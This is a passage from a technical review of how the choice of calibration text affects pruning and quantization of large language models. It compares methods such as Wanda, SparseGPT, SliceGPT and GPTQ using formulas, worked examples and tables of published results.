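Working layer by layer makes it feasible to prune very large models. *SparseGPT* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, reports pruning models with about 175 billion weights in under 4.5 hours. But the objective counts every calibration token equally, and text outside the calibration sample has no influence on which weights are removed.

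### Wanda and magnitude pruning

Suppose the software deletes a single weight w and leaves the others alone. At each token, the output changes by w times the activation that w would have multiplied. The squared changes add up to w²‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the norm of that activation, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares over all calibration tokens. Wanda's score is the square root of this error:

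$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input activations on the calibration text, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. If two weights of 0.5 and 0.3 have activation norms of 1 and 2 on one text, their scores are 0.5 and 0.6, and Wanda deletes the 0.5. If another text gives norms of 3 and 1, the scores are 1.5 and 0.3, and Wanda deletes the 0.3.

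Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.3 in both cases because it uses only the weights. A poor choice of calibration text therefore cannot affect it, but it does far more damage than Wanda. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity and measured how much performance it kept, averaged over general language, commonsense, code and mathematics. Magnitude pruning kept 9.5% of the original performance, and Wanda with calibration text from C4 kept 34.0%.

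Wanda's score also shows how a model can lose an ability that the calibration text doesn't use. If the calibration text is news articles, an activation that is large only on code might have a norm of 0.1, so even a weight of 0.9 would score just 0.09. A weight of 0.05 whose activation has a norm of 3 would score 0.15, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

Wanda's score gives the exact error only for removing a single weight. When several weights are removed, their errors can add up or cancel out, depending on whether the activations they multiply tend to rise and fall together, and the score does not account for this.

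### SparseGPT

SparseGPT does take it into account. It first builds a table, H, from the products of every pair of activations:

$$H = XX^{\top}+\lambda I$$

The small number λ keeps the next step, inverting the table, from failing. The score for each weight, as Bandari and colleagues give it, is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

This is the squared error that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the other weights. After deleting a weight $w_j$, SparseGPT makes that adjustment by adding the following to the weights that feed the same output:

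$$\Delta w=-\frac{w_j}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}\,H^{-1}_{:,j}$$

(In practice SparseGPT goes through the columns of the weight table in order and adjusts only the columns it hasn't reached yet.)

The weights in the earlier example were 0.5 and 0.3, with activation norms of 1 and 2. If the two activations tend to be high together, their products might add up to 1.6. Ignoring λ, deleting the 0.5 and leaving the other weight unchanged gives a squared error of 0.25. SparseGPT deletes the 0.5 and raises the other weight from 0.3 to 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.09.

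Suppose another text gives the same norms, but one activation tends to be positive when the other is negative, so their products add up to −1.6. SparseGPT again deletes the 0.5, but this time lowers the 0.3 to 0.1. Wanda would produce the same model from both texts because it uses only the norms.

SparseGPT therefore uses the calibration text twice, to choose which weights to delete and to set new values for the rest. The new values can increase the error on different text. The model adjusted on the first text has a squared error of 0.73 on text like the second, almost three times what it would be without the adjustment.

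Even with well-chosen text, the adjustment doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues found that with the 2:4 pattern, SparseGPT gave lower perplexity than Wanda on models with about 7 billion weights, but Wanda did better on LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-2-70B.

### Removing layers and directions

Methods that remove larger parts of a model use the calibration text differently. To find the layers that change their input least, ShortGPT compares the list of activations going into each layer, h, with the list coming out, h′, using their cosine similarity:

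$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the layer at most rescaled the activations. ShortGPT averages the similarity over the calibration text, deletes the layers with the highest averages, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

SliceGPT keeps all the layers but makes them narrower. It uses principal component analysis to find combinations of activations that hardly vary on the calibration text, then removes those combinations from the weight matrices. Like SparseGPT, it depends on how activations vary together.

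| Method | What it takes from the text | Does the text change the remaining weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Nothing | No |
| ShortGPT | One similarity per layer | No |
| Wanda | One norm per activation | No |
| SparseGPT | Products of all pairs of activations | Yes |
| SliceGPT | Products of all pairs of activations | Yes |

The methods lower in the table should be more sensitive to the choice of calibration text, and the evidence mostly supports this. Xu and colleagues found that changing the text affected SparseGPT more than four times as much as Wanda on Llama-3.1-8B. They caution that this doesn't prove that adjusting the remaining weights causes the difference. One test would be to choose which weights to remove using one text and adjust the rest using another.

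### ShortGPT against SliceGPT

Ding and colleagues compared ShortGPT and SliceGPT on their two Llama-based models, using five kinds of calibration text for each. ShortGPT removed layers 23 to 28 every time, so all five texts produced the same pruned model. The texts gave slightly different layer rankings, but the same six layers ranked first for removal in each. The rankings would also give the same 13 layers to remove at 40% compression, but the choice would depend on the text if only four or nine layers were removed.

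SliceGPT's results varied widely with the calibration text. The instruction-following model averaged 52.1% on seven classification tests when calibrated on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles, and 64.3% when calibrated on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers.

The effect on code was much larger. Ding and colleagues calibrated SliceGPT on either C4 or Tulu, the instruction data used to train the original model, and then retrained the pruned model on either Alpaca or Tulu. The table gives scores on HumanEval+, where the original model scored 77.5%.

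| Calibration text | Retrained on Alpaca (%) | Retrained on Tulu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.6 | 19.9 |
| Tulu | 69.7 | 69.6 |

With C4 as the calibration text, even retraining on Tulu recovered little of the model's coding ability. SliceGPT had probably removed combinations of activations that seldom vary in ordinary web text but matter for programming. Average classification scores were between 66% and 68% in all four cases, so multiple-choice tests would not have revealed the damage.

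Ding and colleagues conclude that a model's own training data is the best choice for both calibration and retraining. The code results support this, but the classification results don't, since SliceGPT scored 60.3% when calibrated on Tulu, four points below its score with Alpaca. For ShortGPT, the calibration text made no difference to the pruned model, so any benefit from the training data must have come from retraining.

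A method that is insensitive to calibration text isn't necessarily better. At 40% compression, with Tulu used for both steps, the ShortGPT model scored 11.9% on HumanEval+ and the SliceGPT model scored 55.1%.

### How much text is enough?

SparseGPT needs much more calibration text than Wanda, which needs very little. Williams and Aletras compressed LLaMA-7B using different numbers of C4 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and repeated each test with ten draws. They pruned some models to the 2:4 pattern and quantized others to four bits. SpQR is a quantization method that stores the most sensitive weights more precisely. Before compression, the model's WikiText perplexity is 5.68.

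| Method | Perplexity, 1 sequence | Perplexity, 128 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 55.26 | 11.12 |
| Wanda | 12.50 | 11.56 |
| GPTQ | 6.13 | 5.90 |
| SpQR | 5.74 | 5.74 |

With one calibration sequence, SparseGPT's perplexity also varied much more between draws than Wanda's, with a standard deviation of 10.82 compared with 0.15. Williams and Aletras cite an earlier finding by Wanda's developers that eight sequences are enough. SparseGPT was still improving at 128 sequences, and increasing the number to 512 raised its average accuracy by another 0.4 points.

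The formulas suggest why. Many layers in a model of this size take in 4,096 activations. For each of these layers, Wanda has to estimate 4,096 norms, and only well enough to put the scores in roughly the right order, while SparseGPT has to estimate about 8.4 million different products.

SparseGPT can also overfit when it calibrates on a single sequence. At 50% sparsity, about 2,048 of the 4,096 weights that feed each output remain. The sequence has only 2,048 tokens, so those weights could in principle reproduce the original output almost perfectly on the calibration text and still be badly wrong on other text. With 128 sequences, there are 128 times as many tokens as adjustable weights.

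GPTQ uses the same kind of inverse Hessian as SparseGPT but is much less affected by a small calibration sample. Rounding changes each weight only slightly, so the other weights have less error to compensate for.

SliceGPT works better with more than the usual 128 calibration examples. In Ding and colleagues' tests with Tulu text, its average classification score rose from 54.8% with 128 examples to 59.2% with 512 and 60.6% with 2,048.

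More calibration text doesn't help every pruning method. *NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) removes attention heads and neurons, which are groups of weights within a layer. It scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, a measure of how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that weight. Using more calibration examples didn't reliably improve the pruned model and sometimes made it worse. The method's standard calibration set is 32 sequences of 128 tokens, one sixty-fourth of the usual amount.

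The effect of sequence length is less clear. Williams and Aletras cite a finding that it can change question-answering scores when GPTQ is combined with 8-bit activations. Ai and colleagues varied the length but kept the number of sequences at 32, so longer sequences also meant more text. A better test would keep the total number of tokens fixed by comparing 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens with 2,048 sequences of 128. The shorter sequences would cover more subjects and give the model less context for each token.

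### Does the text have to make sense?

Jumbled text can work better for calibration than well-written text. Ai and colleagues compared three samples from BookCorpus, a collection of books. A jumbled list of fantasy characters gave a WikiText perplexity of 105, a factual passage about the Crusades gave 223, and a long nonsensical sentence gave 534. The choice of sample can therefore change perplexity fivefold with this method. The best and worst samples were both incoherent, but three samples are too few to show that coherence doesn't matter.

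Meaning probably matters for some abilities, though, since calibrating on random characters halved the arithmetic score in Bandari and colleagues' control test.

Ai and colleagues choose calibration text by testing it rather than by reading it. They prune a copy of the model with each of up to 50 random samples, measure each copy's KL divergence from the original model on separate text, and keep the sample that gives the lowest divergence. The search takes under ten minutes on one A100 chip. The same four of 20 samples ranked best on three different sets of evaluation text, so the choice doesn't seem to depend much on which set they use.

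A sample chosen this way can still harm particular abilities. With the older method LLM-Pruner, the sample improved WikiText perplexity from 17.45 to 14.02 but lowered average accuracy from 45.7% to 44.1%. The score on the arithmetic test SVAMP fell from 22.3% to 16.0%.

### Letting the model write its own calibration text

SparseGPT's failure with a single sequence is an extreme case of overfitting, in which the compressed weights fit the calibration sample but perform worse on other text. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Shin, Park and colleagues was the first to show that text generated by the original model reduces overfitting.

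Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, developed the idea into a general method in which the original model generates the calibration text before it is compressed. A language model is trained to imitate its training data, so the text it generates should resemble that data. This is useful because many companies no longer release their training data. Across several models and compression methods, Williams and colleagues found that self-generated text was consistently competitive with real text and often better.

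However, a model writing freely may produce little code or mathematics, so Xu and colleagues prompt it for four kinds of text: general articles, everyday scenarios, Python functions and mathematics problems with solutions. They discard passages whose perplexity, a measure of how hard they are for the original model to predict, is unusually low or high for their kind. For mathematics, they keep only passages with a perplexity between 2 and 4. They then choose 32 of the remaining passages of each kind, favouring those that repeat the fewest four-word phrases.

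With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, prompting for four kinds of text and filtering the passages raised Llama-3.1-8B's average retention from 46.7% with freely written text to 57.1%. Prompting for the four kinds but choosing passages at random gave only 49.2%, and filtering without the four kinds gave 44.8%, which is lower than with freely written text. With Wanda, the full procedure gained only 1.9 points over freely written text, as one would expect if Wanda depends less on the calibration text.

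The four kinds of text match the four groups of tests behind the average, which favours the procedure. It also did better on a separate set of tests, scoring 61.4% against 52.5% for free writing, but those tests covered the same four abilities. The result is weak evidence about abilities that the prompts don't cover.

Self-generated text can also contain errors. Xu and colleagues' filter checks how predictable a Python function is, but not whether it runs. They suggest this may be why calibrating on real text of the same four kinds preserved more of the model's coding ability, 52.3% against 47.3% with self-generated text.

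## Why do studies disagree about the choice of calibration corpus?

Studies disagree mostly because they compress and test models in different ways. Those that find little effect tend to quantize models, or prune them lightly, and average the scores from multiple-choice tests. Those that find a large effect tend to prune heavily, especially with SparseGPT, and look at mathematics and code separately. These differences don't explain all the contradictions. Those that remain are mainly over whether calibration text should resemble the task.

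### One study cited for both conclusions

Williams and Aletras ran the first large comparison in 2023. They compressed each of nine models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT families with two quantization and two pruning methods, using ten calibration sets from each of five corpora, which produced 1,800 compressed models. Three of the corpora (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) consist mainly of web pages. The other two are Wikipedia and a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news articles.

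The table gives Vicuna-7B's average accuracy (%) on ten tests. The original model scored 64.3%. Both pruning methods used the 2:4 pattern.

| Calibration corpus | GPTQ, 4-bit | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 62.9 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| News articles | 62.7 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| RedPajama | 63.2 | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 63.1 | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| Wikipedia | 62.9 | 53.4 | 54.3 |

With SparseGPT, the choice of corpus changed the score by 3.6 points, the largest effect for any of the nine models. With GPTQ and Wanda it changed the score by half a point or less.

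Later papers describe these results in opposite ways, and each description fits part of the table. Williams and Aletras call the variation "substantial", and *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* cites them for the claim that the corpus can matter more than the compression method. Xu and colleagues cite the same study as finding only modest changes.

Which corpus looks best also depends on the measure. When Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT, Wikipedia gave the best WikiText perplexity of the five corpora (9.96, against 11.06 for C4) but the lowest accuracy (52.0%, against 53.9% for C4). WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, so the calibration text matched the test text.

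### Quantized models and random punctuation

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, tested whether quantization needs meaningful calibration text by comparing RedPajama with random punctuation marks on six models. With 4-bit GPTQ, calibrating on punctuation clearly harmed OPT-6.7B, one of the older models. The other five, including Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, did about as well with punctuation as with RedPajama.

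The researchers also calibrated on the full test sets of ARC-Challenge and PIQA, including the answers. Even this didn't significantly raise the quantized models' scores on those two tests.

Paglieri and colleagues base their explanation on outliers, which are activations far larger than the rest. Calibration helps the software find them and round the weights accordingly. OPT has very large outliers, and its activation patterns change with the text, so unsuitable text can lead to poor rounding. In the newer models, the outliers are smaller and the patterns change little with the text. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the number format used to train OPT caused its outliers, but they didn't test this. *DuQuant* (2024), which presents another quantization method, also reports that the corpus has a relatively minor effect on LLaMA-2-7B and links outliers more to the model's weights than to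 the calibration text.

Paglieri and colleagues question whether Williams and Aletras's differences are statistically significant, because most of them fall within two standard deviations. But those standard deviations describe the spread of single draws, and an average of ten draws is about three times as precise. The half-point gap between RedPajama and news articles with GPTQ is roughly four standard errors, so it is probably real, though too small to matter much. With SparseGPT, the 3.6-point gap is at least six standard deviations, so the objection doesn't apply.

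Paglieri and colleagues measured only WikiText perplexity and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. On those tests, calibrating in languages other than English made no difference to Llama-3-8B. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* reports large differences for the chat version of the same model, also with 4-bit GPTQ. With English calibration text, the model scored 31.2% on mathematics and 34.8% on code. Japanese text lowered the mathematics score to 16.7%, and the worst language for code lowered the code score to 13.3%.

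This could mean that quantization is sensitive to the corpus on written answers but not on multiple choice, though the numbers are hard to trust. The paper gives the same two English scores for calibration on C4 in one experiment and on WikiText in another. It also reports that Qwen2.5-7B's code score with GPTQ fell from 57.7% to 34.0% when the calibration set grew from 16 sequences to 128. If adding ordinary text can lower a score by 24 points, a gap of similar size between languages may have little to do with language. Paglieri and colleagues' conclusion is well supported for multiple-choice tests but remains open for mathematics and code.

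### Similarity to the training data

Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models*, proposed that calibration text works best when it resembles the model's training data. They tested this by pruning DCLM-7B, whose training data is public, to the 2:4 pattern with Wanda. They used 20 draws from each corpus and averaged the pruned model's accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests. The model scored 62.9% with its own training data, 62.5% with C4, 62.3% with SlimPajama (a cleaned-up version of RedPajama) and 61.0% with Wikipedia.

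The corpora came in the same order with two other pruning methods, and also when ranked by how much their three-word phrases overlap with those in the training data. The overlap was 0.070 for C4, 0.016 for SlimPajama and 0.008 for Wikipedia, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of phrases.

The differences in accuracy are unlikely to be due to chance, because each corpus was sampled 20 times. The explanation for them is less certain, because three corpora would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and Wikipedia differs from web pages in subject and style as well as in overlap. Williams and colleagues provide some independent support for the explanation. With SparseGPT, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.8% when calibrated on text it had generated itself, which should resemble its training data, and 50.9% when calibrated on Cosmopedia, a collection of text generated by a different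 model.

Ji and colleagues also found that the choice of corpus matters more as more of the model is pruned. With Wanda, the best and worst of the four corpora differed by less than 0.1 points below 50% sparsity, by 0.5 points at 50% and by 2.3 points at 60%. With the 2:4 pattern, the difference was about 1.9 points. Using more text didn't close the gap, since going from 64 to 2,048 sequences changed the average by only 0.1 to 0.2 points for each corpus.

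At 60% sparsity, calibrating DCLM-7B on Wikipedia or SlimPajama gave worse results than magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Xu and colleagues found that magnitude pruning did far more damage than Wanda, whichever corpus was used for calibration.

### What an average can hide

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed most of the effect of the calibration corpus because those studies averaged over similar multiple-choice tests. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B using 15 corpora and several mixtures, with eight random seeds each, and measured retention separately for four abilities. Their general score combines trivia questions with two versions of LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The commonsense score combines two multiple-choice tests, PIQA and ARC-Easy. The model has to write programs for the code score and solutions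 for the mathematics score.

The table shows retention, in per cent, after SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights. The GSM8K calibration text comes from the benchmark's training questions, and MetaMath is a larger set of problems derived from them. The balanced mixture contains equal numbers of general, commonsense, code and mathematics sequences.

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
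|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

The paper's headline claim is that calibration strategies 2.85 points apart in commonsense accuracy differ by 51.9 points in code retention, but the two figures come from different pairs. The balanced mixture differs from MetaMath by 2.85 points in commonsense accuracy and from C4 by 51.9 points in code retention. The mixture and C4 differ by only 0.8 points in commonsense accuracy (68.8% and 68.0%), so the correct comparison is more striking than the published one.

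The two figures also use different units. If the original model solved 40% of the programming problems, a difference of 51.9 points in retention would be about 21 points in accuracy, which is still a very large effect from changing 128 sequences of text.

Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways an average can hide such effects. One is by leaving out an ability. Neither PIQA nor ARC-Easy involves code, so their scores could not show that the model calibrated on C4 had lost nearly all its coding ability.

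Even an average that covers every ability can also hide differences between corpora, because gains in one ability can cancel losses in another. When Wanda removed 60% of the weights, average retention with C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K and MetaMath was between 34.0% and 34.9%. But general retention varied by 7.2 points among the four, code by 7.1 and mathematics by 5.7. Calibrating with C4 preserved the most general ability but the least code and mathematics, so its average was close to the others.

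*Think Before You Prune* (2025) found a similar trade-off in reasoning models. Calibrating on worked mathematics preserved more mathematical ability than calibrating on ordinary training text, but the score on the science test GPQA-Diamond was 2.2% lower. Calibrating on the model's own reasoning worked best, but most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers kept only the final responses.

### How far the mixture helps

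With SparseGPT, the balanced mixture's lead over C4 grows with sparsity. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average retention over the four abilities, in per cent.

| Sparsity | C4 | MetaMath | Balanced mixture | Lead over C4 (points) | Lead over MetaMath (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 81.7 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 62.1 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 17.2 | 4.1 |
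| 60% | 40.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 18.8 | 8.8 |

The lead of the mixture of four kinds of text over C4 grows mostly before 50% sparsity. Its lead over MetaMath, the best single corpus at 60%, is negligible at 30% and only becomes large at 50% and above. An engineer who prunes lightly therefore gains a lot by replacing C4 but very little by using the mixture instead of MetaMath alone.

Removing code from the mixture lowered code retention at 60% sparsity from 52.3% to 19.9%, and removing mathematics lowered mathematics retention from 37.8% to 18.6%. But the mixture is a compromise. A user who needs only mathematics would do better with MetaMath, and a mixture with extra code raised code retention to 59.8%.

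The paper's claim that the mixture beats each individual corpus holds for SparseGPT but not always for Wanda. At 40% sparsity with Wanda, the mixture averaged 82.7%, below Wikipedia (85.3%), MetaMath (83.7%) and GSM8K (83.5%). At 30%, MetaMath was slightly ahead of the mixture.

At 60% sparsity, the averages for Llama-3.1-8B span 18.8 points across corpora with SparseGPT but only 4.4 with Wanda. A floor effect may account for part of this difference. The Wanda-pruned model kept less than 20% of its code and mathematics scores with every corpus, which leaves little room for corpora to differ. In Qwen2.5-7B, which Wanda damaged less, the mixture led C4 by 13.9 points with Wanda and 23.9 with SparseGPT. But the method itself also seems to matter, because in the 70-billion-weight Llama, which was well above the floor, the mixture led by only 3.7 points with Wanda, compared with 13.3 with SparseGPT.

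### Tests that the corpus builders did not use

The mixture includes training questions from GSM8K and the programming set MBPP, and the main evaluation includes the test questions from both. The mixture's advantage could therefore come from familiarity with the style of those tests. To check this, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine other tests, using SparseGPT at 60% sparsity. The mixture still led for Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 64.4%, against 56.6% for MetaMath and 44.4% for C4.

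Some of the new tests overlap with the old ones. The code score comes from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which reuse problems from HumanEval and MBPP with stricter checks. The result for code (56.8% with the mixture and 6.8% with C4) is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of programming. The mathematics tests are separate from the old ones, and on them the gap shrank from 23.3 points to 19.0. One of them, MathQA, is multiple choice, so a badly damaged model can still score points by guessing.

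For this model, C4's advantage in general ability didn't carry over to the new tests. C4 preserved more general ability than MetaMath on the main tests (60.7% to 46.2%), but MetaMath led on the new ones, a reading test and a set of factual questions (52.6% to 44.2%). Two of the three main tests of general ability were versions of LAMBADA, so they mostly measured the prediction of words in running text, which one would expect C4 to preserve. For Qwen2.5-7B, C4 stayed ahead on both sets.

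### Which properties of the text matter?

Xu and colleagues also looked for properties that would predict a corpus's effect. They measured six properties of the 15 corpora, such as how often phrases repeat and how predictable the text is for the original model. They correlated each property with each of the four abilities, for both pruning methods at 40% sparsity. Two or three of these 48 correlations would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

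Only one correlation remained significant after the correction. With Wanda, corpora that repeated more four-word phrases preserved less general ability (rank correlation −0.79), and this result held when the researchers left out any one of the 15 corpora. With SparseGPT, the same correlation was weaker, at −0.58.

The paper's introduction puts more emphasis on another pattern, in which text with higher perplexity preserves general ability and text with lower perplexity preserves mathematics and code. With Wanda, perplexity had a correlation of 0.71 with retention of general ability and −0.53 with retention of mathematical ability. Neither correlation was statistically significant after the correction, and Xu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory. The experiments that removed one kind of text from the mixture are better evidence, because they changed the text directly.

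### Should the text match the task?

Ye and colleagues tested task-matched calibration text on financial questions. They compared WikiText and C4 with a mixture of training examples from ten financial tasks, using the same amount of text for each. After pruning, switching from WikiText to C4 raised some scores and lowered others, while switching to the financial examples raised most of them.

The table gives the points lost on numerical questions with WikiText as the calibration text, and the points regained with the financial examples.

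| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: lost | Regained | Qwen3-8B: lost | Regained | Llama-3.1-70B: lost | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 1.7 | −1.0 | 1.6 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Wanda, 4:8 | 40.8 | 8.1 | 22.0 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 2.3 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that matched text helps more when compression has done more damage. Across 90 combinations of method and task in the two 8-billion-weight models, the rank correlation between damage and recovery was 0.74. They recommend measuring the damage first and collecting special calibration text only if the damage is large.

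The calculation exaggerates this correlation somewhat. Damage is the original score minus the WikiText score, and recovery is the financial score minus that same WikiText score, so both rise if the WikiText model scores too low by chance. This can't explain the whole pattern, since losses reach 40 points and the gains under pruning persisted with other WikiText samples, but it could matter for the quantized models, whose losses are small.

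Factors other than damage also matter. SparseGPT models regained 42% to 62% of what they had lost on numerical questions, whereas Wanda models regained only 20% to 25%. SparseGPT may have done better because it adjusts the remaining weights, but the Wanda models were also pruned in a stricter pattern.

The financial text repaired 53% of the errors GPTQ and SparseGPT had introduced but only 16% of the errors the original model made. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the text restores lost ability. But a question the original model could answer is easier for any version of the model. To show that the financial text was responsible, they would also need to count how many of the same errors C4 repaired.

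*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* supports matching calibration data to the subject being tested more broadly. It compares WikiText with question sets about commonsense, mathematics and code, using two models and four compression methods. In all 24 comparisons, the matching set raised the score for its own subject. The average gain in mathematics was about 6 points for quantized models and 4 for pruned ones. Gains this consistent are hard to attribute to chance, even though the paper's code scores are unstable elsewhere. Scores in other subjects usually fell, however. For example, calibrating SparseGPT on mathematics raised Llama-3-8B's mathematics score from 19.2% to 23.6% but lowered its commonsense score from 41.9% to 39.6%.

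The evidence for matching the language is weaker. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (Kurz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that calibrating in the target language mainly preserves perplexity in that language and doesn't reliably preserve task performance. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* reports that matching the language helps on translated versions of ARC and HellaSwag. Accuracy on HellaSwag tends to follow perplexity, so better perplexity could raise HellaSwag scores without helping on other tasks. This would reconcile the two findings, but neither study tests it.

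### Tests that could not show an effect

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, pruned models using nine calibration corpora and ran 24 tests. They claim that logical reasoning and semantic similarity (judging how the meanings of two texts are related) are robust to the choice of corpus, while sentiment classification and some question answering are sensitive to it. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the nine corpora, in per cent, averaged over three pruning methods and two sparsities.

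| Test | Paper's description | Guessing | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Robust | 50 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| MedNLI | Robust | 33 | 34.3 | 34.9 |
| LogiQA | Robust | 25 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| WNLI | Robust | 50 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| SciQ | Robust | 25 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| COPA | Robust | 50 | 78.3 | 81.1 |
| MRPC | Robust | 50 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Easy | Sensitive | 25 | 62.3 | 66.2 |
| Yelp | Sensitive | 50 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

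The first four tests are at or near chance with every corpus, so they couldn't have shown an effect. SciQ is saturated over the range the table covers, since LLaMA-7B scored 93.8% at 10% sparsity and 94.2% at 50%. COPA is better evidence of robustness because its scores are well above chance and vary by less than three points. MRPC varies by 5.0 points, more than ARC-Easy, which the paper calls sensitive.

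Ding and colleagues were also surprised that some scores rose with sparsity. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, LLaMA-7B scored 37% at 50% sparsity and 63% at 80%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model gave one answer almost every time at 50% sparsity and the other almost every time at 80%.

A large gap in scores between calibration corpora may overstate the difference in what the compressed models can do. In one comparison, a Wanda-pruned Llama-3-8B scored 95.6% on Yelp reviews when calibrated on C4 and exactly 50.0% when calibrated on SST2, a set of short film-review excerpts. The corpus clearly matters, but a score of exactly 50% on a two-way test suggests that the model was giving every review the same answer. It may still have been able to tell good reviews from bad ones under a different scoring method.

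The paper recommends tailoring calibration text to the task, but its averages don't support this. Six of the nine calibration corpora come from datasets also used as tests. Only one of the six, WNLI, gave the best score on its own test, where every score was below chance. Calibrating on SST2 gave the worst SST2 score of the nine.

### How much does each difference explain?

Xu and colleagues tested enough combinations to change one factor at a time. The table compares the same seven sets of real text throughout (four single corpora and three mixtures). Each spread is the best retention minus the worst, in points. Retention is averaged over the four abilities, except in rows that compare tests.

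| What changes | What stays the same | Smaller spread | Larger spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT, 60% | 3.9 (commonsense) | 59.4 (code) |
| Sparsity | Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 4.6 (30%) | 18.8 (60%) |
| Pruning method | Llama-3.1-8B, 60% | 3.8 (Wanda) | 18.8 (SparseGPT) |
| Model | Wanda, 60% | 3.8 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 13.9 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

The choice of test changes the spread the most, by a factor of about fifteen, while the other three each change it by a factor of about four or five. The exact factors would differ in other experiments, but they are large enough to explain most of the disagreement about whether the corpus matters. A study that used Wanda at 40% sparsity and averaged commonsense tests would have found almost no difference between the same corpora on the same model.

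The choice of test also explains some of the disagreement about which corpus is best. Ji and colleagues and Williams and Aletras mostly found Wikipedia worse than C4, while Xu and colleagues found it slightly better in their averages at 60% sparsity. But when they used SparseGPT, Wikipedia was worse on the commonsense tests alone and overtook C4 only because the averages included code and mathematics. Bandari and colleagues, who used nine tests, also concluded that C4 is not the best corpus for pruning.

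Newer models seem less sensitive to the choice of calibration corpus when quantized, at least on multiple-choice tests, but there is no sign that the same is true for pruning. Model generation therefore explains less than Paglieri and colleagues' results might suggest. OPT was unusually sensitive to the corpus in their quantization experiments, and also in Williams and Aletras's results for pruning with Wanda, where the corpora differ by 1.9 points for OPT-6.7B and 0.5 for LLaMA-7B. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, are also very sensitive to the calibration text under some conditions when pruned.

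Two disagreements don't fit this account. The first is about whether C4 preserves coding ability. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* reports a code score of 44.3% with C4 and 34.8% with Wikipedia, whereas Xu and colleagues found that C4 destroyed coding ability. They attribute the conflict to their higher sparsity. But the 34.8% matches the first paper's result for 4-bit GPTQ, so that paper's comparison probably involved no pruning. When Xu and colleagues pruned to 40% sparsity with SparseGPT, C4 and Wikipedia preserved coding ability about equally well (72.0% and 72.3%).

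It is also unclear why matched text helped in the financial study but sentiment text failed on sentiment tests. The financial text was a mixture of ten tasks, many with long inputs, while SST2 consists of short excerpts in a single format. Narrow, repetitive text may be harmful even when its subject matches the test, which would fit the one correlation that remained significant after Xu and colleagues' correction. An experiment could check this by keeping the subject fixed and changing only the length and variety of the examples.

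## Can calibration data reverse which compression method wins?

Calibration data can reverse which compression method wins when the methods score close together. If two methods differ by half a point and a new sample of calibration data can move either score by a full point, the winner depends partly on which sample the researcher used. Changing the calibration corpus can also reverse a ranking, or push scores to the test's floor, where the order of the methods means little.

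### The score and the gap

A ranking depends on the gap between two methods, which can be more or less stable than either score. If the two scores have standard deviations of σ_A and σ_B across draws, and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the gap is

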